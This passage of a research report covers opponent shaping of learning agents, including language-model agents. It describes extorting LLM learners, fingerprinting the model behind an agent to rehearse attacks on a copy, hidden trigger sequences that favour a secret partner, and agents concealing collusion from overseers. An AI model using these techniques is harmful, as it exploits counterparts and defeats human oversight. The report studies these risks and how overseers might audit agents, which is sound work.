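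Delay also leaves the learner exposed when its counterpart changes. Suppose a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma has used tit-for-tat to bring a learner to full cooperation, then starts defecting in every round. A learner with a delay of 922 rounds keeps cooperating for those 922 rounds and scores 922 points less than it would have by defecting. The guarantee from Haghtalab and colleagues doesn't help here, because it only ensures that an impatient counterpart plays close to its best immediate reply. That suits a seller, since a buyer's best immediate reply is to buy whenever the price is below the item's value, but in the prisoner's dilemma the best immediate reply is to defect.

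### The cost of private learning

A differentially private learner has to react weakly to each round, which slows its learning. Li and Ye explain that earlier differentially private algorithms all cap the step size, so these algorithms can't learn faster even when one action is clearly best.

The extra regret can still be modest. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts*, give a bound of about

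√(T log N) + T^(1/3) × log N / ε

for a learner with N actions whose opponent fixes all its moves in advance. With ten actions, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, the first part is about 1,500 points and the second, which is the cost of privacy, is about 2,300. Together they come to roughly 0.004 a round, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

A learner that sees only the payoff of its chosen action can combine noise with delay. In *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits*, Asi, Raman and Talwar (2025) group rounds into batches of about 1/ε, average the losses in each batch and add noise to the average. With ten rounds in a batch, changing one round moves the average by at most a tenth, so less noise hides the change. The regret bound grows in proportion to 1/√ε, so at ε = 0.1 it is about three times as large as without privacy.

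Both regret bounds assume that the opponent's moves don't depend on what the learner does, but a shaper's moves always do. The batching algorithm stays private against an opponent that reacts, but its regret bound no longer holds. Li and Ye show that when one action never loses anything, a private learner's regret grows only with logarithms of T and N if the opponent's moves are fixed, but must be at least on the order of √T / (ε log T) if the opponent reacts. For a million rounds and ε = 0.1, that is about 720 points. But their proof requires at least 2T actions, so it doesn't establish similarly high regret in small games.

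Privacy adds more regret when the best action keeps changing. Asi, Raman and Saha prove bounds for opponents that do not react, in which the ordinary part of the regret grows with the square root of the number of changes and the part due to privacy grows in direct proportion to that number. With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, their lower bound implies that privacy adds about 46 points of regret for a single change, ignoring constants. The learner needs that much more evidence before it can respond without revealing too much about any one round.

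Noise sometimes helps the player that adds it. *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses games in which the state changes linearly and each player's costs are quadratic, as in some models of traffic and power grids. The paper gives conditions under which privacy noise raises a player's costs, but also identifies games in which well-designed noise lowers them. This noise hides the targets the players are aiming for, and the paper does not test it against a shaper.

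A learner could also use differential privacy to protect its payoffs instead of its counterpart's moves. This may be more promising, because a shaper that doesn't know the payoffs has to spend time exploring. *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games* (2025) studies players who exchange messages to find an equilibrium in a network of two-player games. Its privacy condition prevents anyone who observes the messages from working out a player's payoffs with high confidence. The paper proves that strong privacy and a close approximation to equilibrium can be incompatible. A learner faces a similar conflict, because the better its play suits its payoffs, the more that play reveals about them.

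## Can language-model agents hide how they adapt?

The learners discussed so far follow rules that a developer wrote down and could keep secret. An agent built on a large language model also adapts, but it doesn't follow a rule that anyone wrote down. Even a developer who knows every detail of the training method may be unable to predict how the agent will treat a counterpart that has just broken a promise.

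A language-model agent can adapt in two ways. First, its developer can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. For example, a company might retrain a negotiating agent every month on records of its past negotiations. Second, the agent can adapt between these updates, while its weights stay the same, through in-context adaptation. This is possible because each reply depends on all the text the model receives, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far and any stored notes from earlier conversations.

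### Why adapting in context counts as learning

A model with fixed weights gives each possible next move a probability that depends on all the text it receives. After every round, the software adds the new moves and messages to this text, which changes the probabilities. The model therefore maps the agent's experience to its future play, as a learning rule does.

Small sequence models can learn this way quickly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents with randomly chosen strategies, which the agents had to infer from the moves. After training, the agents could identify an opponent's strategy and settle on the best reply within a single game, without any change to their weights, and another agent then learned to extort them.

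A counterpart supplies part of c. It can influence an ordinary gradient learner only through its moves, but it can also send a language model promises, threats or false claims about the game.

A counterpart can study the agent's responses by starting many conversations that differ in one move or message. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, each one begins with a fresh learner, so the counterpart has resettable access. Randomness in the agent's replies only slows this down. If a change of wording raises the agent's chance of cooperating from 60% to 70%, the counterpart needs about 350 conversations with each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the change raises it from 60% to 90% instead, about 30 with each wording are enough.

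### Shaping a language model through its weights

The first experiments on shaping between language models used learners whose weights change. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion weights.

Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. As with Shaper, the learner updated after every episode and the shaper only after the whole trial. The learner used PPO. Both players' prompts included the payoffs and the last pair of moves. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each of the four outcomes in the trial. The shaper had no access to the learner's weights or learning rule.

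In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
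| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The ordinary learners' average of 2 in Chicken combines the scores of winners and losers. In every run, one player ended up going straight and the other swerving, and which player won varied. The shaper consistently got the outcome it preferred.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained shapers against learners that initially chose the first action (cooperating, in the prisoner's dilemma) about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Across these starting policies, the shapers averaged 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in Chicken.

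In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it earned only 0.10, less than it would get under ordinary extortion. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. The learner probably didn't adjust fast enough to escape.

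Slow learning may also explain some of the result in matching pennies. The researchers set the learner's learning rate for that game to a tenth of its value in the other games, because two ordinary learners settled on predictable moves at the higher rate.

The shaper's extra information was not enough to produce these results. An ordinary learner given a count of outcomes within each episode still ended at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and scored near zero in matching pennies. In Chicken it beat its opponent 2.60 to 1.38, but it lost 1.00 to 3.00 after the labels for the opponent's actions changed.

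Shaping also helped some learners. In a stag hunt, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a learner averaged 3.96 each. In a prisoner's dilemma changed so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3, the learner's average rose from 1 to 2.86, even though its own payoff for each outcome stayed the same.

These results show that a shaper can work without information about how a language model updates its weights, but not that it can shape an agent it hasn't trained against. The researchers trained a separate shaper for each kind of learner, often with different settings, and tested it on the learner it had trained against. According to the paper, the learner starts from its original policy only once, at the beginning of training, so the two seem to have developed together. If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs was one trial, a pair played 100,000 to 150,000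 rounds. That is far fewer than the billions of rounds in some of the earlier experiments, but still a lot of practice against one learner.

The games were also tiny. Each move was a single letter, and the agents could neither talk to each other nor reason before choosing. A commercial agent would probably be harder to shape through its weights. If its developer retrained it monthly on data from thousands of customers, any one counterpart would supply little of that data and would have to wait five months for the five updates that each ShapeLLM trial included.

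### Practising on the same model

In-context adaptation gives a counterpart quicker results, and the developer can hide less because many agents run on the same few publicly available models. Once a counterpart knows which model an agent uses, it can practise on that model without contacting the agent, either by downloading an open model or by paying for access to a proprietary one. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) points out that going to the model's vendor also avoids any limit the application places on messages. Restricting accounts therefore hinders practice much less against an agent that runs on a common model than against one with an unusual learning rule.

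A copy of the model is more useful to a counterpart than restarting the interaction with the agent. An in-context learner's current state is mostly text, so the counterpart can give the copy the conversation so far and compare how it responds to several possible next moves. The counterpart lacks only the agent's hidden prompt, any private memory and the agent's random draws.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider can identify the model behind an application. They trained a classifier on replies from 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. They tested it on combinations in which every part was new. The classifier identified the right model 90% of the time after three queries and 95.3% of the time after eight. Asking a model for its name worked badly, because several open models gave their name as ChatGPT.

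The classifier can identify new models without retraining by storing a sample of each one's replies and looking for the closest match. It identified models it had not trained on 81% of the time this way. It had more trouble telling closely related models apart, and did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried a defence that detects two revealing kinds of reply and replaces them. This cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy recovered once the queries stopped prompting those replies. With just 30 ordinary requests, such as to summarise a paragraph or find a synonym, the classifier still identified the model about 90% of the time. An agent that refused ordinary requests would be useless, so Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical method can fully disguise a model while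 keeping it useful.

### What a hidden prompt or private memory adds

Long and detailed system prompts make a model harder to identify, at least for older methods. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models under 18 hidden prompts, including prompts for coding, shopping and medical assistants. LLMmap, an older method, picked the right model from 27 candidates only 36.6% of the time.

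Part of this drop came from comparing the agent's replies with samples collected under a single general prompt. With samples from a variety of prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4%. Li and colleagues' method did much better, choosing the right model 80.6% of the time and including it among its top five 92.1% of the time. It compares how each candidate continues the agent's replies or answers follow-up questions about them. The agent's replies are usually much longer than the original question, which reduces the hidden prompt's influence on the comparison.

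Li and colleagues assume that the service uses the same model throughout the test. A developer could break this assumption by secretly switching between models, but every model would have to do the job well. A counterpart could also plan against the mixture's average response, as it can with any secret random choice of learning rule.

A hidden prompt may protect the agent more by changing its behaviour than by disguising its model. Suppose the prompt combines 20 yes-or-no instructions, which allows about a million versions. An observer with a copy of the model could test how well each version predicts the agent's moves. By the earlier log N bound, its forecasts would be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 690 moves on average. A single negotiation is unlikely to last that many moves, but an agent that deals with thousands of customers would make far more. Computation could be a bigger obstacle,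 since the observer would have to run the model about a million times for each move.

No one appears to have measured and published how much protection a private memory adds. If an agent keeps separate notes on each counterpart, it has no notes on a new account, and a counterpart can guess much of what the notes about it contain. Notes from dealings with others would be harder to guess, and a public copy of the model would not include them. Researchers also do not seem to have tested how well practising on a copy without the hidden prompt prepares a shaper for an agent that has one. The results for M-FOS suggest that a mismatch could considerably reduce the shaper's gains.

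### How language models respond to rewards

If all language models adapted in much the same way, a counterpart could predict how an agent would adapt without identifying its model or guessing its prompt. Several studies have measured how models respond to experience and found some quite regular patterns.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted a learning rule to language models' choices in bandit tasks. Like the two learners compared earlier, the rule has a step size and a sensitivity. When both options were equally good, the models updated slowly but chose almost deterministically. Their estimated sensitivity was about 5, the highest value the analysis allowed, so the true figure may be higher. A few lucky rewards at the start could therefore give a model a lasting preference for one of two equal options.

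When one option was better, the estimated step sizes rose to between 0.17 and 0.33. If an option stops giving rewards, its estimated value falls by at least half after four unrewarded choices at a step size of 0.17, and after two at 0.33. A counterpart that controlled the rewards could use the step size to judge how long a model would keep choosing an option after its rewards stopped.

The step-size estimates were very reliable for all the models studied. The sensitivity estimates were less reliable when one option was better, and their reliability varied with the model and its sampling settings. A developer who adjusts only the sampling settings may thus make the agent's choices more random without changing how fast it learns.

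### How language models respond to opponents

Language models often cooperate more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma, but their responses to an opponent's moves are harder to summarise. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) describes earlier studies in which models punished defection quickly but had limited ability to infer an opponent's strategy from past moves.

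*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fontana and colleagues had three models play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random at various rates. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate unless the opponent defected in more than about 30% of rounds, but Llama-3 behaved differently.

An opponent could exploit a threshold like this. With the payoffs used at the start of this report, an opponent that defected in 30% of rounds against a model that kept cooperating would average −0.7, while the model would average −1.6. Both would get −1 from full cooperation. But these models are several years old, and random opponents don't try to find the threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how a current agent would respond to a shaper.

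*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. The researchers varied the reward for cooperation and the probability of another round. Both factors affect how much people and simple reinforcement learners cooperate, but they had little effect on the GPT-3.5 agents, which cooperated at high rates throughout. Many played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally. An unconditional cooperator doesn't adapt, so an opponent can exploit it by defecting.

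### Do the patterns hold across models and prompts?

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models cooperated more than people did. Changing the prompt to rename the moves "blue" and "yellow" did not remove the difference, and neither did adding instructions meant to discourage explicit game-theoretic reasoning.

However, models and people with similar average cooperation rates can respond differently to experience. People in the comparison data cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing. A model could briefly match the human rate without changing as people did over repeated rounds or under a different partner arrangement. The paper cautions that it used only one human dataset and one set of payoffs. It also recommends measuring how often models cooperate after an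 opponent cooperates and after it defects. Those rates would also be the most useful information for a shaper.

Other evidence suggests that prompts strongly affect how models play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the instructions heavily influenced play, so the prompt was chosen from several for giving the most consistent results. Published results from a prompt chosen this way may make models look more predictable than they are. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether a game involved, for example, diplomatic relations or casual friends.

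In the ShapeLLM experiments, before any training, the model cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma 60% of the time when the two actions were called H and K, but only 12% of the time when they were called I and X. Yet the trained shapers exploited learners almost completely with either pair of labels. So a prompt can change how an agent starts without protecting it from a shaper that has time to learn how it responds.

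An agent's account of its opponent may not help a counterpart much in predicting the agent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) shows models the payoffs and past moves of a repeated game and has them estimate how likely the opponent is to choose each action. The paper's subtitle attributes models' difficulties to "Broken Links Between Observations, Beliefs, and Actions". If a model's beliefs about its opponent do not determine its moves, a counterpart has to study the moves instead.

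### Fitting a rule to a language model

Researchers are still comparing candidate rules for how language models learn in games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) considers several: repeating actions that have earned high rewards, fictitious play, mixtures of the two, and reasoning about what the opponent expects. The simpler rules have only two parameters, so an opponent could estimate them from a short record of play if one of those rules were correct.

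An observer needs more data to infer a more flexible learning rule. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares models and people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. One of its baseline rules keeps a score for each of the three moves after each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, for a total of 243 scores. To see every history ten times, an observer would need at least 810 rounds, and many more if some histories were rare.

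A developer can avoid relying on a model's unknown habits by having an ordinary algorithm choose the agent's moves and using the model only for conversation. If the agent sets prices from a short list, for example, the developer could use a no-swap-regret algorithm, whose protection does not depend on secrecy.

This is much harder when the moves are sentences. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) explains why for fictitious play in repeated negotiation. Negotiators rarely repeat a message word for word, so the agent can't simply count the opponent's past moves, and no program can search every possible sentence for the best reply.

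## What cooperation is lost when agents cannot read each other's learning?

An agent that hides how it responds to experience also hides this from counterparts that would have been willing to cooperate, and it may leave them with no reason to do so. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 point in the current round, whatever the other player does. If the other player then cooperates in the next round instead of defecting, the first player gains 2 points. Suppose a point in the next round is worth 0.96 of a point now. Cooperating pays for itself if

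0.96 × 2 × (rise in the other player's chance of cooperating next round) > 1

so the rise must be more than about 0.52.

Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, rather than defecting, raises the probability that it cooperates in the next round from 0 to 1, and cooperation is clearly the better choice. If that player privately replaces some of its replies with coin flips, the increase shrinks by the share replaced. Once it replaces more than about 48% of its replies, a counterpart that knows this does best to defect in every round.

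If both players use tit-for-tat, much less noise is enough to do harm. When a coin flip produces a defection, the players copy it back and forth until another coin flip ends it. Even if only 1% of replies are coin flips, all four outcomes become equally likely in the long run, and each player averages −1.5 a round instead of −1.

Doubt can have the same effect as noise. If a counterpart thinks it is equally likely to be facing tit-for-tat or a player that ignores its moves, the expected rise is 0.5, just below the threshold, so the counterpart defects.

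### When is it worth testing the other player?

The calculation about doubt leaves out what a counterpart could learn by testing the other player. Suppose both have been defecting, and the other player either plays tit-for-tat or is the unresponsive kind, which always defects. The counterpart can cooperate once, then defect in the next round while it watches the reply. If the other player cooperates, it is playing tit-for-tat, and the counterpart can return to cooperating and end up about 22 points better off, after discounting, than if both had kept defecting. If the other player defects, the counterpart has lost 1 point. The test is therefore worth making if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 4%.

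Doubt therefore need not prevent cooperation if the other player responds quickly. Suppose instead that a responsive player starts to cooperate only after its counterpart has cooperated alone for several rounds. If the player is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive, a counterpart that keeps cooperating until a response is due can expect to lose by the test when the wait is ten rounds or more. Many learners respond more slowly than that. The small gradient learner used earlier needed 20 updates to become mostly cooperative, and private noise would make the trend harder to see.

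In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, agents reliably learned to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could predict how the other would play against it and anticipate the other's next learning step. To avoid predicting each other's predictions forever, each sometimes had to choose a move that did not depend on the other. Because the agents could read each other's decisions as well as each other's learning, the result does not show what readable learning would achieve alone.

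### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Shaping can lead to cooperation as well as exploitation, and Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. They compare naive learners with learning-aware agents, which see many episodes in a row and so can see how others change. Their prisoner's dilemma adds 2 to each of the payoffs used above, which leaves the cost and benefit of cooperating the same. The explanation has three steps:

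1. A learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. When two such extorters train against each other, each rewards the other for cooperating more, and both become cooperative.
3. In a group that contains both kinds of agent, these pressures combine. Training against naive learners draws agents out of defection and towards extortion, while training against other learning-aware agents draws them from extortion towards cooperation.

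A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the agents no longer seeing anyone learn. The agents changed only between long sequences of episodes, so no change was visible within a sequence. They therefore never saw that constant defection makes others less cooperative later, or that something like tit-for-tat makes them more so. This is some of the closest evidence on how concealment could reduce cooperation, although these agents were not hiding anything.

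The same explanation accounts for the cooperation between M-FOS agents that had first trained against naive learners. It also fits LOLA's faulty assumption, described earlier, that the other player will yield. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few of the other's learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, both tried to extort and did badly. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one of the policies trained to look 20 steps ahead and paired it with a new naive learner, it extorted the learner.

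Meulemans and colleagues then used recurrent networks that had to infer from the moves what kind of player they were facing. In a mixed group, networks trained with the new method, COALA-PG, cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners.

This success depended on detecting a faint signal. The naive learners averaged each update over many games played in parallel, so any single move had little effect on them. COALA-PG adds up these small effects across games. The M-FOS training rule gives the current episode too much weight relative to them, and when the same networks trained with that rule, the whole group ended up defecting. A learner that deliberately made its response harder to detect might cause the same collapse. This is an inference, because the experiment varied how the learning-aware agents trained, not how visible the naive learners' responses were.

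### Agents that adapt within a single game

Weis and colleagues found that cooperation can emerge without a separate group of naive learners. Their agents are open to extortion because they adapt within a game. The agents' weights also change between games, so they can learn to extort others. Each agent can therefore both shape others and be shaped by them.

In the main experiment, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. No agent was told whom it faced. Weis and colleagues trained agents either with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or with a new method in which the agent learns to predict the course of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. Agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other.

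To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages. In the first stages, described earlier, a second agent learned to extort one with frozen weights that had trained only against fixed opponents. The second agent averaged about 0.9 a round with the new method and about 1.25 with A2C. In this game, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The A2C agent's play was irregular, which suggests it had found a more complicated weakness than the one ordinary extortion exploits.

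Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. During a game, each got the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates then reinforced this, so both became cooperative. The result was less stable with A2C, where the agents at first moved towards cooperation but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

The researchers also ran the main experiment without the fixed opponents, and the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the fixed opponents stayed but the agents were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. The table compares these results with those of Meulemans and colleagues.

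| Experiment | Whom the agents trained against | Result among the trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues | Only other learning-aware agents | Defection |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Naive learners and learning-aware agents | Cooperation |
| Weis and colleagues | Only other learning agents | Defection |
| Weis and colleagues | Fixed opponents and learning agents, not identified | Cooperation |
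| Weis and colleagues | Fixed opponents and learning agents, identified | Defection |

### Why did identifying the opponent destroy cooperation?

In the last row of the table, the agents cooperated only when they did not know whom they were facing. This is weaker support for secrecy than it appears, because not knowing the opponent made the agents watch its moves and adjust to them. Weis and colleagues saw that, partway through training, agents opened their games by trying to extort whoever they met. This led to more cooperation against another learning agent, but if the moves revealed a fixed opponent that did not reciprocate, the agents mostly defected.

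An agent that already knows its opponent does not need to learn this skill. It can work out a reply to each fixed opponent from the information it receives, and defect against every learning agent, whatever that agent does. Other agents then gain nothing by rewarding it for cooperation.

Hiding opponents' identities therefore helped cooperation, apparently because it forced the agents to adapt in ways that others could see and influence. Hiding how the agents adapted would probably have hurt cooperation, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers gave agents the full policy of each fixed opponent, but for a learning opponent they gave only a signal that it was learning. They never revealed or hid a learning rule.

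A direct test would keep the opponents' identities hidden and make the agents' adaptation gradually harder to read, for example by replacing a growing share of their replies with coin flips. By the earlier calculation, the incentive to cooperate should disappear by the time about half the replies are random. Cooperation might collapse well before that, because agents also have to discover the incentive by trial and error. No published experiment appears to have run this test.

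### Partners that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with

A shared goal does not guarantee cooperation if one partner can adapt in any way. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* for a game in which Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions. Alice scores 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. She knows the payoffs but not how Bob adapts.

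Some partners are impossible to learn about for a simple reason: they never forgive a mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek exclude these by requiring Bob to be "open-ended". Whatever has happened so far, if Alice now commits to one action forever, her long-run average must be the same as if she had chosen that action from the start. They prove that for any algorithm Alice uses, there is still an open-ended Bob against whom she falls short of her best fixed action by an average of at least

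½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

points a round, where δ can be as small as desired. With ten actions this is about 0.32 points.

The proof depends on what Alice does when Bob plays at random. If she eventually settles on one action, Bob can wait until she has almost certainly settled, then start to match only the action she was least likely to choose. She will probably never find out that this action would have earned her 1 point a round. With ten actions, she gets about 0.1 points a round instead.

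If Alice never stops exploring, Bob can predict when she is likely to give up on her current action and play at random until after that point. If she had stayed with any action a little longer, he would have matched it forever. The wait he requires grows as the game goes on. An algorithm that might either settle or keep exploring does no better, because Bob can use whichever plan hurts it more.

This Bob is an artificial opponent designed with full knowledge of Alice's algorithm. The learner that Zhang and colleagues built to defeat a given shaper also relies on knowing its opponent's algorithm. For some of Alice's algorithms, no computer program could carry out Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether Alice could succeed if both players had to be programs. The theorem therefore does not imply that Alice would fail with ordinary partners.

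It helps to identify what a partner needs in order to cooperate. If Bob's response to each action settles within a limited time, whatever happened before, earlier algorithms guarantee that Alice will eventually do as well as her best fixed action. Many natural learners do not meet this condition. If Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has chosen one action for 1,000 rounds, she has to play another for about 1,000 more before he follows her, and she would learn little from a shorter trial.

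This condition limits only how Bob behaves, so an agent with a secret learning rule could still meet it by responding promptly and consistently when a counterpart changes its behaviour. A developer who wants both secrecy and cooperation should therefore probably avoid long delays and hidden triggers, although a prompt and consistent response is also easier to shape.

### Reciprocity without a model of the learning rule

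Some agents reach cooperation by returning good for good and harm for harm, without needing to know how the other player updates its policy. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained such agents using the Advantage Alignment formula given earlier. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit them.

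The method also worked in a larger game, Commons Harvest, in which seven players pick apples that stop growing back if everyone picks too many. Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their agent alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, their agents averaged 1.63, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* reports a similar success in a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. Agents using Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including some that received extra rewards for supporting climate-friendly companies. The researchers had first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, because the simulation was not really a social dilemma at the original setting. *Learning Robust Social Strategies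 with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to try to make language models cooperative but hard to exploit.

Reciprocators, which appeared earlier in the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, use a simpler rule. According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), the agent keeps a balance of how much the other player has raised or lowered its expected return compared with a baseline. It then gets an extra reward equal to

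balance so far × effect of its current action on the other player's return

If the balance is +3, for example, an action that raises the other player's return by 0.5 earns a bonus of 1.5, while at −3 the same action carries a penalty of 1.5. This kind of reciprocity is not a complete defence, since M-FOS outscored Reciprocator in that tournament.

These methods suggest that agents can still cooperate when much about the learning rule is secret. But the methods still require information about what the other player wants. In one bargaining game, players' valuations of the items were originally private. Duque and colleagues made them public because their agents used the opponent's valuations, which would otherwise have given them an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. Reciprocators likewise need an estimate of how their actions affect the other player's return.

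### What happens to weaker learners?

In mixed groups playing the prisoner's dilemma, the agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other but continued to extort naive learners. A naive learner that adapts in an easily readable way can thus help more capable agents learn to cooperate, yet not get a fair share of the benefits itself.

Shaping sometimes benefits the weaker learner. In a simplified version of the game CleanUp, two players pick apples, which grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. The COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners still scored higher than they did with agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples and fewer interruptions. Learners in the ShapeLLM experiments also gained from shaping in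 the stag hunt and in one version of the prisoner's dilemma.

One naive learner in a large group could benefit from hiding its adaptation if it would otherwise be extorted. If every naive learner did so, the learning-aware agents might lose the experience that leads them to stop defecting, though no experiment has tested this. Developers may be able to avoid the problem by supplying readable learners in simulation, as Weis and colleagues did with their frozen agent. Their agents would then learn to reciprocate before meeting other developers' agents, without exploiting any real user's agent.

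A shaper can also aim for a fair result. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner designed to benefit both players. It mostly accepts changes to its strategy that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that narrow the gap when it is large. Its opponent is a selfish learner, which accepts any small change that raises its own payoff.

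McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. When one of them used the fairness rule instead, most pairs ended up cooperating. Even if both players began by always defecting, the fair learner started to cooperate occasionally because this raised the players' combined payoff. It could then make its cooperation depend on the other player's, until cooperating became the selfish learner's best reply.

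The fair learner needs to know both players' payoffs, but not how the selfish learner searches for improvements. Earlier results suggested that hiding payoffs hinders a shaper more than hiding the algorithm does. Hiding payoffs would probably also hinder cooperative counterparts more, although no one seems to have compared the two in an experiment.

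## Can the rule be shown to overseers and hidden from counterparts?

A developer can show an agent's learning rule to an overseer (anyone responsible for checking the agent, such as a regulator, auditor or evaluator) without showing it to counterparts. The simplest way is to share it in confidence. Cryptography also lets a developer commit to the rule in advance, or prove that the agent followed the rule without revealing what it is. But an overseer often needs more information than the rule itself, and the developer can provide it only if it has kept the right records.

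### What an overseer needs the rule for

To reproduce what an agent did in a harmful incident, an investigator needs its learning rule, its internal state at the time, everything it received from others and any random draws it made.

An overseer also has to tell whether a hidden rule is meant for defence or deception. Suppose an agent defects unless it sees one secret sequence of moves, like the learner with a hidden trigger described earlier. Its developer may have added the trigger to frustrate shapers, or to let a favoured partner identify itself and get better terms. Outside testers would probably never find the trigger, and if they did, they couldn't tell its purpose from the agent's behaviour. An overseer with the code and the developer's design records has a much better chance of doing both.

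Overseers may also need to look inside the agents to detect collusion or manipulation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in exchanges that look exactly like harmless ones, even to an overseer who sees all their communication.

### What unrecorded randomness takes away

The small learner described earlier tosses a private coin at each update. After twenty updates against tit-for-tat, its probability of cooperating is typically between about 0.8 and 1. If it then defects, an investigator with the code and a full record of both players' moves can't work out the exact probability it was using. The investigator could do so with a record of the coin tosses, which would take up only 20 bits.

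If overseers can't see the random draws, a developer also has an excuse for suspicious defections. Suppose an agent's rule is to defect at random in 10% of rounds, and it defects in the one round where a large contract is at stake. The developer can call this bad luck, and may be right. An overseer who has the seed can check by recomputing the draw for that round, but otherwise has to wait for a pattern. Even 18 defections in 100 high-stakes rounds would not be proof, because the stated rule would produce at least that many about 1% of the time.

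For a language-model agent, the records also need to include the exact model version, the system prompt, any stored notes and the sampling settings. The same calculation can still give slightly different results on different hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions work on removing these differences. A developer could also log the probabilities the agent used for each choice.

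### Filing the rule in confidence

EU financial regulators can already ask for much of this information. Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment firms, requires a firm to tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm. The regulator may then require a description of the firm's strategies, the parameters or limits on its system, its main controls and its testing, and may request further information at any time. The firm doesn't have to tell its trading partners any of this, and the directive binds the regulator's staff to professional secrecy.

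The technical standard that fills in the details is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. It requires firms to:

- record every material change to their trading software, including when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it
- review and validate their algorithms every year
- be able to replay past orders and transactions
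- keep detailed records of every order for five years, if they use high-frequency techniques

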